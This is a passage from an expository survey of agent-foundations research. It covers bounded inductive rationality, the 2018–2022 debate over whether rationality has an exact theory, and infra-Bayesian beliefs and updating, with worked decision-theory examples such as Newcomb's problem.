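Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, proposed a new criterion for choices instead of beliefs. In each round t, the agent picks from a finite set of options, called a decision problem, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't pick, so it doesn't need an account of what they would have brought. The agent aims only at the current round's reward.

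With each choice, the agent gives an estimate eₜ of the reward it will receive. A **hypothesis** likewise consists of a recommended option and a promised reward hₜ for each choice. The criterion is relative to a class of hypotheses, such as all those a program can compute within some time limit, and has two conditions.

Under the **no overestimation** requirement, the average amount by which the agent's estimates eₜ exceed its rewards rₜ, (1/T) · Σ(eₜ − rₜ) for rounds 1 to T, must not stay above zero in the limit.

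**Coverage.** A hypothesis outpromises the agent when hₜ > eₜ. If this happens only finitely often, the agent owes the hypothesis nothing. If it happens infinitely often, the agent must test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some set of rounds M, and its record there,

Σ(rₜ − hₜ), summed over the rounds in M so far,

must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the hypothesis outpromises the agent. The agent may reject a generous promise only if tests keep showing the promise to be false.

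An agent that meets both conditions for every hypothesis in the class is a boundedly rational inductive agent. In the five-and-ten problem, let the bills be worth 0.5 and 1, and suppose the agent always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10, expect 1" then predicts a higher reward than the agent does in every round. Any test of the hypothesis pays exactly 1, so its record stays at zero and the agent has no grounds to reject it. The agent must therefore estimate at least 1 from some round onwards. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn 1 on average, which means taking the $10 in nearly every round. The rich trader in Garrabrant's example kept its influence because nobody tested its claims about the $10, whereas coverage requires the agent to test a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward before rejecting it.

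Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance in every round. Its allowances add up to infinity, which guarantees it further tests, while the average paid out per round shrinks to zero. The total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, so the agent explores without Garrabrant's permanent 1% loss.

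If the hypotheses run within a given time limit, the agent needs more time than they do only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. This is much less computation than the trading firm in logical induction needs. But the agent can't run within the same limit as the hypotheses. If it could, some hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. That hypothesis would always promise more than the agent does and never be tested.

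These guarantees, too, hold only in the limit. In the proof's example, hypothesis i gets an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. Suppose the agent has settled on the $5, and the first hypothesis to recommend the $10 is tenth on the list. That hypothesis would need more than 10²¹ rounds to save enough to outbid an estimate of 0.5. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also satisfies the proof's conditions and would cut this to under 1,000 rounds. However, it permits more overestimation along the way, and the criterion gives no basis for choosing between the two allowances.

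If some option reliably pays at least a certain amount, and an efficient program can identify both the option and the amount, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. It therefore can't keep losing money to someone when it could safely walk away. It also learns to value unpredictable options at their average payoff. For example, if it can't predict distant binary digits of pi, it learns to prefer a sure 0.6 to a bet that pays the value of such a digit.

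Another result concerns a choice between two options. The first pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that chose deterministically would know its own choice and then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent picks it.

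Coverage doesn't remove Garrabrant's other difficulty. In the game with the $100 bonus (with payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1), an agent that has settled on the $10 may test "take the $5, expect $104" only on rare days that the inductor doesn't predict. Each test then pays about $6 instead of $104, so the agent can keep rejecting the better policy and still meet the criterion.

### Games, and a choice of criteria

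The theory's result about games shows how much the criterion leaves open. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 0.75 each, two defectors get 0.25 each, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0, so a player can guarantee itself 0.25 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both more than this. These patterns include steady cooperation and ones in which each player gets barely more than 0.25.

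Cooperation can last if one agent defects whenever the other tests defection. Suppose both agents estimate 0.7 and nearly always cooperate. On rare rounds, one of them tests the hypothesis "defect, expect 1", and the other defects in the same round. The tester gets a reward of 0.25 instead of 1, so it has a valid reason to reject the hypothesis. The proof uses a pair of agents built to coordinate this way. It doesn't show that two agents designed separately would do so.

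Agents that use logical inductor decision theory, by contrast, converge "more or less" to correlated equilibria, according to *Logical Time*. In a correlated equilibrium, players may coordinate through a shared random signal, and no player could gain by departing from its part. The proof of convergence is in *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a better outcome whatever the other player does, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. The two theories thus differ on whether rational agents can cooperate there.

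No one has proved that either theory is a special case of the other. Oesterheld and colleagues were partly inspired by logical induction, and they conjecture that logical inductors with some randomization could be used to build their agents. Their criterion requires estimates of reward but not consistent beliefs, so they also ask whether a modified criterion would imply the coherence that logical inductors have.

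One existing criterion comes from the study of learning from repeated choices, where researchers usually ask that average regret shrink to zero. Regret is how much less an agent earns than a benchmark. In the offer above, an agent that takes the 0.5 has a regret of 0.5 every time, because the other option would supposedly have earned it 1. Randomizing can fix this, but Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring it, partly because low regret can mean low earnings. In one of their examples, an agent that always picks the first option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always picks the second earns 0.25 with no regret. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Philosophers disagree about the rational choice there, so adopting a criterion that settles such cases means taking a side.

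Stuart Russell and colleagues had earlier proposed judging an agent's design instead, by asking whether it is the best program a given machine could run. Such programs are generally hard to find, whereas the auction is a general recipe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes another candidate, an agent with beliefs about whole universes that include itself. The agent treats its own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do, and chooses its best response on that basis. Infra-Bayesian physicalism takes a different approach to counterfactuals.

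The theory of bounded inductive rationality is good evidence for the method behind logical induction, because a test against every strategy in a limited class works for choices as well as beliefs. It is weaker evidence for the logical induction criterion itself, because extending the method from beliefs to choices required new decisions about what counts as success, and other researchers have made those decisions differently. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as "one answer" for an agent that must judge what an unfamiliar program will do before it can prove anything. For agents that can read each other's code, the survey describes nearly all possible designs as unexplored.

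## The dispute over whether rationality has an exact theory, 2018 to 2022

Richard Ngo named realism about rationality in a September 2018 essay explaining why he doubted it. He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a precise equation and prove things about it. Biologists rely on fitness, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its environment. Realists, as Ngo described them, think intelligence is more like momentum, while he thought it was more like fitness. He refused to count AIXI as the simple and powerful theory they hope for, because it relies on brute force, just as he wouldn't call physics a simple and powerful description of biology. In 2020 he restated realism as the belief that intelligence stays well defined however far it increases. He suspected that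 "perfect rationality" makes no sense, just as "perfect fitness" makes no sense even though one animal can be fitter than another.

Ngo did not see logical induction as a counterexample to his view, though it looks like one because it is an exact criterion that some computable reasoner meets.

### Whether logical induction describes a limit

Ngo grouped logical induction with AIXI as an attempt to understand intelligence through its most extreme case. He expected a useful theory to come instead from studying how actual minds work. Einstein made progress in physics by imagining very high speeds, but Ngo doubted that anyone could have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that lived forever or had unlimited offspring.

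Demski replied that logical induction is about limited reasoners, because logical uncertainty comes entirely from limited computing power. He thought the theory described how a reasoner improves, not an ideal that it approaches. He conceded that logical inductors still need enormous computation, since researchers had started from idealised rationality and tried to "drag it down to Earth". Ngo answered that this approach would achieve little if the ideal is incoherent. He argued that if AIXI isn't worth studying, then AIXItl, a version with limits on running time and program length, probably isn't either. Demski thought that Bayesian decision theory was a useful starting point despite its flaws, and that logical induction had done better than AIXItl because making it computable had required solving new problems.

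The criterion supports Demski's view. It applies to the whole sequence of beliefs, and Diffractor had proved that a reasoner who held the final beliefs from the first day would fail it. But the theorems that follow from the criterion don't specify how soon their results will hold. Ngo's doubt about learning from extreme cases therefore still applies to logical induction's guarantees, even if it doesn't apply to the definition.

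### A simple theory of complicated minds

Kosoy thought that the realists' outlook was mostly correct, but did not accept every claim that Ngo attributed to them. The core of Kosoy's argument has three premises.

1. A theory has to be at least as complicated as a description of what it covers. No simple equation gives the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those on all planets. A fairly simple theory can still explain which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely.
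2. Human and animal brains are messy because of particular facts about their biological hardware, the environments in which they evolved and the accidents of evolution.
3. A theory of all possible minds doesn't have to include those facts.

The general theory can therefore be simple even though each mind is complex. Kosoy added that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, because it is the set of rules people use to find the correct physics. Ngo found this hard to answer but was not persuaded. He pointed out that mathematics lets people analyse tic-tac-toe but is much more complicated than the game. He also thought that most human reasoning consists of noticing patterns and linking vague concepts, which nobody was close to formalising.

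The tic-tac-toe example is a good reply to the claim about physics, but it doesn't address the three premises. Their weakness is that they don't show how much the simple theory would explain. For example, a theory of every possible continent might be correct, but a sailor could still learn almost nothing about Africa from it.

Another participant, who had once agreed with Kosoy, objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The school method of multiplying two tables of n × n numbers takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a far more complicated one about n^2.4. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, that is a billion steps, 250 million and 16 million. Better reasoning might likewise require ever messier programs. Kosoy replied that there might be a best method that mathematicians can understand or an endless series of better, more complicated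 ones, and that mathematicians could probably prove which. Similarly, a theory of intelligence could define intelligence by a simple criterion, and relate intelligence to computing power and program length, without supplying a simple program.

Kosoy also rejected the contrast between momentum and fitness. General relativity defines momentum exactly only if space-time becomes flat at great distances, which it doesn't in the real universe. Biologists can define fitness as an expected number of descendants and use it in mathematical models. An inexact concept can therefore have an exact theory.

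Kosoy cited cryptography as evidence that such theories are useful. Engineers learn from its theorems what guarantees are possible and under which assumptions, then find a practical design and check that the assumptions hold. Kosoy also wondered whether Ngo, who had refused to count AIXI, would refuse to count learning theory, the mathematics of how well a program can generalise from examples.

### Research that does not need realism

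Demski had already said in 2018 that his disagreement with Ngo wasn't about realism. "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world," he wrote, and he said the same of a true decision theory and a true notion of intelligence. Issa Rice, writing as riceissa (2020), collected this comment with statements by other MIRI researchers in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*. HRAD, short for "highly reliable agent designs", is a name for MIRI's theoretical work on agents.

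Demski argued that people are deeply confused about what words like "rationality" and "agency" describe, that making AI safe seems fairly hopeless while they remain so confused, and that mathematics has a good record of clearing up confusion. This argument doesn't require a single ideal of reasoning. In a review of Ngo's essay, he said he saw rationality as more like fitness than momentum. Evolutionary biologists study fitness without worrying much about exactly how real it is. He compared MIRI's researchers to people telling biologists that they should want to invent the theory of evolution, since something must explain the similarities between animals.

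If Demski is right, the value of logical induction is not evidence for realism, because someone could reject realism completely and still think the theory had clarified what it means to be uncertain about a digit of pi.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought realism was the best argument for MIRI's confidence in its approach. He argued that if rationality is like fitness, understanding it mathematically might be fascinating but not very useful. For example, someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study their effects on animals rather than what makes animals fit. Demski replied that biologists have built on the concept of fitness, for example in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. He thought fitness had few everyday uses mainly because evolution is slow.

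### How much an imprecise theory can support

Shah then restated his objection without using the word "real".

1. People build complicated things in layers, and they can add many layers only if they can ignore the details of those below. A programmer who writes "x + y" in the language Python gets the sum and can forget about the machine. In the language C, the programmer has to remember that a very large sum may not fit in the space set aside for it.
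2. An imprecise theory supports only one further level. From the theory of evolution, one can conclude that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, which is a direct application. Engineers built search engines many levels above logic gates, and this was possible because logic gates behave so predictably.
3. Real AI systems are at least two levels above MIRI's theories. The theory would first have to change machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce the system.
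4. Theories of embedded agents will always be imprecise. They are unlikely to come with useful error bounds, since theories of how deep learning generalises had no tight bounds except in special cases that left out its main successes.

It follows that nobody will be able to use these theories to build real systems. Shah held the last two premises with "weak confidence".

The notes *Something like realism about rationality* point out that Ngo originally questioned whether a mathematical theory existed, whereas Shah mainly questioned whether one would help. The notes suggest that Demski would reject the fourth premise, while Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI would reject the second because they expected even imprecise insights to be enough.

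Daniel Filan, who was more sympathetic to realism, began with the second premise. He argued that people had built successful companies on imprecise theories of management, and the government of the United States on an imprecise theory of liberty. Shah replied that these were only one level above their theories. Filan then counted levels for logical induction, using an example he called unrealistic. Logical inductor decision theory would be one level above it, and a group of agents using that theory and behaving well together would be two levels above. There would also be levels below, because someone would have to implement the inductor with a machine learning algorithm, which would depend on numerical software and, in turn, on hardware.

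Filan agreed that each extra level is another place for something to go wrong. If each of ten levels holds independently with 95% probability, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. But he thought a mathematical theory with known error bars could make up for this. Computers work even though transistors sometimes fail, because their designers allowed for failures. For example, if a component is wrong 5% of the time, the majority vote of three independent copies is wrong less than 1% of the time.

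Filan's reply is strong when errors are known and independent, but logical induction doesn't meet those conditions. Its criterion gives no error bars for a particular day, and researchers proved finite bounds for related theories only later. The first level in Filan's example already had a known problem, since Garrabrant had described a logical inductor decision theorist that takes the $5 every day. That error is systematic, so three copies of the agent would all vote for the $5. Shah's argument was stronger for the theory as it stood in 2020, though Filan's reply shows what a better theory would need to include.

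### Building one agent or predicting any agent

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, turned Shah's idea into a definition. They call a theory **precise** if it can scale to two or more levels of abstraction or indirection, and **imprecise** if it can scale to at most one. Abstraction means leaving out detail, as Python does. Indirection is the number of steps between a theory and its intended result, such as the steps from MIRI's theory to machine learning and then to a finished AI system. In their example from economics, a precise theory would lead from one person's preferences to markets, then to the whole economy, and finally to inflation and recessions.

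David Manheim had criticised this definition in a comment on Rice's original post. He argued that every added level loses some predictive power, even in physics. Physicists can move between quantum theory and Newton's laws because they know how much accuracy they lose. Economists often keep the model of perfectly rational people because, although they know it is wrong, they have some idea how wrong. They can't yet work out how more realistic psychology would affect a whole economy. Manheim's point explains why error bounds matter so much in the dispute between Shah and Filan. It also shows that a theory can be exact without being precise in this sense. The logical induction criterion has an exact definition, but whether it is a precise theory depends on what people manage to build with it.

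Rice and Manheim also developed Demski's distinction between two things a theory of agents might do. Let P(x) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how the agent x will act.

**Building:** there is some agent x for which P(x) is true.

**Predicting:** P(x) is true for every agent x.

A theory for building agents needs to let people design at least one advanced agent that they understand, while a theory for predicting agents has to work for whatever agents other people produce, including neural networks whose reasoning nobody can follow. One participant in the 2018 discussion made a similar point about flight, saying that a full account of how birds work is very complicated, but engineers needed only a small part of it to build machines that fly faster than any bird.

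Demski expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. He thought that predictions about arbitrary agents would have to be much rougher, because nobody can be sure exactly what a learning system will learn in a complex problem. Kosoy argued that any program that accurately predicts an agent can be regarded as an instance of that agent, and thought that a theory for predicting every agent was too ambitious. Rice's theorem, named after Henry Gordon Rice, shows that no program can determine for every program whether its behaviour has some given property. Kosoy hoped instead for a practical algorithm that is provably safe or, failing that, one that resembles an impractical but provably safe algorithm. Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about MIRI's work, because they directly concerned the AI that people would build.

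The researcher John Wentworth wanted a theory that could analyse an arbitrary agent, and thought the problem was solvable. He later compared the aim to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to quantum mechanics but lets physicists predict things they could never work out from it directly. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a theory, since a theory can be useful for most agents without covering every possible program.

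Logical induction is an existence proof, so it is closer to building than to predicting. It is incomplete even as an example of building, because people can't easily see why the algorithm assigns a particular probability to a particular sentence. Its limitation as a tool for predicting is more basic, because nobody can tell whether an unfamiliar program is a logical inductor by watching it for a while. A program can set bad prices for any finite time and still meet the criterion, or set good prices for any finite time and still fail it.

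### From a satisfiable criterion to a best one

An existence proof shows that some reasoner meets a criterion C. The strong version of realism that Ngo described requires something more like a simple criterion that good reasoners meet, bad ones fail, and no equally good criterion contradicts. An existence proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the requirements in C are consistent with one another, and many other sets of requirements might be consistent too.

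The proof could be evidence for realism even though it doesn't imply realism. Suppose researchers would have a 90% chance of finding a satisfiable criterion with many useful consequences if realism were true, and a 60% chance if it were false. Finding one would then multiply the odds on realism by 90/60, or 1.5, which would raise an even chance to 60%. These numbers are invented, but a modest increase seems about right. A realist would expect such a discovery, but so might a sceptic like Ngo, who said he was optimistic about using mathematics to describe things in general. The evidence is a little stronger than it would be in most fields, because reasonable demands on an embedded agent often contradict each other.

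The criterion also counts against realism because it leaves much undecided. A set of different numbers has only one ascending order, but a great many reasoners are logical inductors, and two of them can assign probabilities that differ by 50 percentage points to infinitely many sentences. Ngo attributed to realists the claim, among others, that a given body of evidence fixes an objective degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Logical induction doesn't support that claim, since both reasoners meet the criterion and it doesn't favour either. One participant drawn to realism was troubled by a similar feature of AIXI, whose behaviour depends on the choice of programming language.

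This is much less of a problem for Kosoy's version of realism. Complexity theory is exact even though it doesn't pick out one best program for every purpose. Logical induction likewise provides a family of standards for beliefs, one for each class of traders. It is less clear that the family extends to choices, where theories with a similar structure differ on whether rational agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

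If people started from different demands and arrived at the same theory, that would be better evidence for a best criterion. This happened with computation in the 1930s, when several quite different definitions of what a machine can calculate turned out to be equivalent. Demski's unpublished theorem about universal methods would be a small example of this, because it implies that the methods that satisfy a weaker criterion are the same ones that satisfy the original.

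A commenter, Villiam, thought that critics expected too much of a first attempt. Villiam imagined one group of early astronomers who insist that planets move in circles and another who insist that nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but in Villiam's view the people who eventually explain the planets will be its intellectual descendants. Ngo agreed about planets but asked what would happen if the two groups were studying what makes people happy or what makes a new company succeed. The first group might spend years writing elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications, while the second made progress by experiment. Neither the analogy nor the existence of one criterion for reasoning settles whether reasoning is more like planetary motion or more like Ngo's examples.

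### What would change their minds

Demski said that even a strong argument against realism would not much change his view of MIRI's research. He admitted to believing something "kind of like" realism, and he generally accepted Shah's view that the disagreement was about whether any theory of rationality is precise enough to build a hierarchy on. Shah said that learning there was a theory of rationality comparable to the theory of evolution would change his views significantly, but would not by itself convince him that more work of MIRI's kind was worth more than the alternatives.

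Kosoy's theory of intelligence assumes reasoners no more powerful than ordinary computers. Kosoy said this assumption would be wrong if human intuition relied crucially on physical processes that no computer can imitate, though Kosoy thought that unlikely. But the debate over matrix multiplication produced no result that Kosoy would have counted against a theory of intelligence, so the broader claim that an exact theory exists is hard to test.

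Ngo's position changed the most. In 2020 he was enthusiastic about clearer concepts and imprecise theories of intelligence, but he did not expect precise technical research to lead to them, and he wanted the work to draw more on cognitive science and less on logic. By the autumn of 2025 he had changed his position "dramatically" and endorsed something very close to the realism he had once criticised, though he said he would need to reread his essay to know how close. He now thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics, and he gave game theory as a central example of the study of intelligent agency. His comment didn't mention logical induction or credit any particular theorem, so it is not evidence that formal criteria had settled the dispute.

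Ngo was commenting on an essay by Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, which compares research on agents to the early theory of computation. Before anyone had built a general-purpose computer, Alan Turing and others had worked out what one could do, largely by thought. An anonymous critic replied that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal theory, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful but forget the much larger amount that didn't. Another reader, aysja, answered that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that a large share of scientific progress has come from concepts first reached by reasoning, such as information theory and Turing machines.

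The critic also asked what any of these theories predicted about humans or existing AI systems. Altair said that the theory under development was not yet ready to make strong, checkable claims. Cole Wyeth, who had studied AIXI with Hutter, offered one prediction from a related theory. Wyeth had expected language models to be reasonably good at predicting data drawn from Solomonoff's distribution without extra training for the task, and reported that they apparently are. Wyeth called the connection very loose. The prediction tests Solomonoff's ideal of prediction, and nobody in the discussion proposed a similar test for logical induction.

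## Infra-Bayesian beliefs for a world too large to model, 2017 to 2020

The other main difficulty for embedded agents is that they are too small to model their whole world. Kosoy addressed it by letting a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. This idea grew into infra-Bayesianism, the account of belief and choice that infra-Bayesian physicalism is based on.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

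Suppose a machine prints an endless string of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 1, while the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated to predict. A person would soon notice the pattern and bet on it, but a Bayesian agent might never do so. Each of its hypotheses must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, so a hypothesis that predicts the even bits correctly can still lose credibility by getting the odd ones wrong.

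For example, a Bayesian might have only two hypotheses. Under the first, every even bit is 1 and each odd bit has a 90% chance of being 1. Under the second, every bit is a fair coin toss. Suppose the even bits are all 1 but the odd bits are all 0. Each pair of bits then has a probability of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 under the pattern hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the coin hypothesis. Each pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of coin tosses by 2.5, and ten pairs multiply them by more than 9,000. The Bayesian ends up giving the next even bit about a 50% chance of being 1, even though every even bit so far has been 1.

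More hypotheses would help, but an embedded agent cannot include all the ones it might need. As Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, points out, a forecaster always needs more computation than any hypothesis it considers, so it can only include the truth if its environment is simpler than itself. Kosoy replaced complete hypotheses with **incomplete models**. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over sequences of observations, where "convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The model "every even-numbered bit is 1" is the set

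M = { μ : μ(every even-numbered bit is 1) = 1 }

One distribution in this set makes the odd bits fair coin tosses, another makes them all 0, and a third makes them encode an encyclopedia. The model doesn't rank these possibilities. It combines ordinary probability with Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which a reasoner assigns no single probability.

Kosoy proved that, under mild technical conditions, every countable collection of incomplete models has a forecaster that learns whichever of them are true. If the true distribution belongs to a model in the collection, the forecasts converge to that model with probability 1. In the example, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that the next even bit will be 1, and that the even bit a hundred places later will be too. It may learn nothing about the odd bits, which could even come from an opponent who reads each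 forecast before choosing the next odd bit.

The proof uses gamblers who bet against the forecaster, much as traders bet against a logical inductor. Each model has gamblers who bet only when the bet is favourable under every distribution in the model. A fixed-point theorem again guarantees that some forecasts leave the gamblers as a group with no net profit. This limits how much any one gambler can win, which in turn limits how often the forecaster can assign far too low a probability to a true pattern such as the even bits.

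Incomplete models can also restrict probabilities. Suppose a sensor has three possible readings and gives a uniformly random one 30% of the time. Each reading always has at least a 10% chance, and the set of all distributions that meet these minimums describes the sensor's noise without describing what it measures.

Kosoy's theorem sets no deadline for learning and leaves computing time aside. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved a bound on the errors for a narrower class of models, which specify a lowest and highest probability for each next bit. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail on such models. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown this for the rule that every even bit repeats the bit before it, a failure like the one described earlier in a variant of AIXI. Kusum's forecaster avoids this by using a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device described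 earlier. Let dₜ be the distance between its forecast at step t and the range the model permits, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the ranges. If the model is true, then

2 · (expected total of d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …) ≤ (K + C) · ln 2

where C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the forecasts miss the permitted range by more than ten percentage points fewer than 3,500 times on average. As with the limit on a trader's gains, the bound counts mistakes without dating them, and no real computer has the oracle.

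### Choosing by the worst case

In August 2020, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* extended incomplete models from forecasting, where the forecaster only observes, to decisions, where an agent's choices affect what happens next. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy wrote it, and Kosoy supplied almost all the ideas and theorems. Diffractor is Alexander Appel, according to adamShimi, who wrote an early summary of the theory.

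The simplest infra-Bayesian belief is a **credal set**, a convex set of probability distributions that is closed, meaning it includes its boundary. A standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 discussion of decisions under uncertainty, in which an urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone who knows only this has a credal set in which the probability of drawing red ranges from 0 to 1. If they learn that at most 25 balls are red, they can narrow the range to between 0 and 0.25.

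An agent with a credal set judges each policy by its worst-case expected value:

V(π) = the minimum of E_P[U] over all P in C(π)

Here π is a policy, U is the agent's utility and C(π) is the set of distributions over what might happen if the agent follows π. The agent chooses the policy with the highest V(π), a rule called **maximin**.

Suppose an agent believes that every even bit is 1 and knows nothing about the odd bits. It considers shares that pay $1 if a statement about the next bits is true.

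| Shares | Lowest expected payment | Highest expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| "The next even bit is 1" | $1 | $1 |
| "The next odd bit is 1" | $0 | $1 |
| "The next odd bit is 0" | $0 | $1 |
| Both shares in the odd bit | $1 | $1 |

The agent would pay nothing for either share in the odd bit alone but up to $1 for both together. Unlike ordinary expected values, the worst-case values of the two shares don't sum to the worst-case value of the pair, because the distribution that is worst for one share is best for the other.

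The agent could also toss a coin to decide which value of the odd bit to bet on. This guarantees an expected 50 cents if the source of the odd bits can't predict the toss, and nothing if it can. Diffractor and Vanessa treat the coin as part of the environment, because an embedded agent can't assume it has a source of randomness that nothing else in the world can read or bias.

### Why updating needs a constant

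Updating a credal set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in it, can make an agent abandon a good plan. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a simple game. The agent sees a fair coin land, then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments, Copy and Reverse Heads, which reward it as follows.

| Coin and answer | Reward in Copy | Reward in Reverse Heads |
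|---|---|---|
| Heads, says "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads, says "tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails, says "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails, says "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which raises its reward in Copy without lowering it in Reverse Heads. If it also says "tails" on heads, its expected reward is 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so the worst case is 0.5. If it says "heads" on heads, its expected reward is 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. An agent following maximin therefore always says "tails".

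Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a 50% chance, so Bayes' rule gives no reason to favour either. Each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both answers have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

The comparison has left out what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. An infra-Bayesian belief keeps track of this amount. In general, the belief is a set B of pairs (m, b). The measure m gives a weight to each outcome, like a probability distribution except that the weights don't have to add up to 1. The constant b is the expected value that came from possibilities the agent has since ruled out. The worst-case expected value of a payoff f is then

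V_B(f) = the minimum of m(f) + b over all pairs (m, b) in B

where m(f) is the total of f's values multiplied by their weights. A credal set is the special case in which the weights add up to 1 and every constant is 0.

After the coin lands heads, that outcome keeps its weight of 1/2 in both environments. The constant is 0.5 for Copy, because the agent would have earned 1 in the other half of cases, and 0.25 for Reverse Heads.

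| Answer | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the values the agent calculated before the toss, so it keeps to its plan. This agreement between earlier and later preferences is called dynamic consistency.

The full rule also rescales the values. Write [f, g] for a payoff of f if the observed event happens and g if it doesn't. The updated value of f is

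(V_B[f, g] − V_B[0, g]) / (V_B[1, g] − V_B[0, g])

In the game, V_B[0, g] is 0.25 and V_B[1, g] is 0.75, so "tails" gets an updated value of 0.5 and "heads" gets 0. If the belief is a single probability distribution, g cancels out and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. For other beliefs, g generally doesn't cancel. An infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs after an observation can therefore depend on its goals and on what it would have done had it observed something else. Logical induction's definition of good beliefs, by contrast, doesn't involve goals.

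### An environment that predicts the agent

Newcomb's problem tests how a theory of choice deals with prediction. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor that is always right has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

In the usual models, an environment responds to the agent's past actions, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to the agent's policy. Diffractor and Vanessa convert such problems into a set of ordinary environments, each with a different prediction built in, and give the agent Knightian uncertainty about which one it is in. With this step alone, maximin still recommends taking both boxes, because taking one box earns nothing if the built-in prediction is "both boxes", while taking both always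 earns at least $1,000.

They therefore add a rule that an agent receives unlimited reward, which they call Nirvana, if it ever contradicts the built-in prediction.

| Choice | Environment that predicts one box | Environment that predicts both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent now takes only the opaque box. It will never collect the unlimited reward, which only stops a wrong prediction from being the worst case, so each policy is valued at what it earns when the prediction is right. The same method works for Garrabrant's bonus game if an accurate predictor sets the bonus, because taking the $5 is then worth $105 and taking the $10 is worth $10. An agent using this method also pays the stranger who asks for $10, if a coin toss replaces the digit of pi.

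The method requires a mispredicted agent to have some chance of reaching a situation where it can prove the prediction wrong. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are clear, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent with this policy should get $1,000,000. But in the environment with the built-in prediction "takes both boxes whatever it sees", the large box is empty. The agent takes both boxes, as its policy allows, gets $1,000 and never sees the full box, so it cannot contradict the prediction. Its worst case is therefore no better than that of an agent that always takes both. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same problem. A driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay later, so a traveller wrongly expected not to pay dies in the desert without a chance to prove the prediction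 wrong.

The method works again if the predictor sometimes fills the large box by mistake, however rarely. For a perfect predictor, one can treat the mistake as possible but infinitely unlikely. One can also stop using sets of environments and specify directly which outcomes each policy could lead to. In another version, Nirvana is worth only the highest ordinary reward from then on. This version suits the theory of learning better but covers fewer problems, because a small chance of exposing a wrong prediction may not outweigh what the agent loses through that prediction. Diffractor later wrote that Nirvana had begun as a "weird hack that happens to work" but turned out to follow from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

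This does not settle the philosophical dispute over Newcomb's problem. People who favour taking both boxes argue that the contents are already fixed, so taking both earns $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. Their argument relies on the two cases that Nirvana removes. The method does show that an agent can use ordinary environments to model a world that responds to its policy. Those environments are still Cartesian, because they affect the agent only through its observations. The bridge transform in infra-Bayesian physicalism was a later attempt to remove that assumption.

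### Learning with incomplete hypotheses

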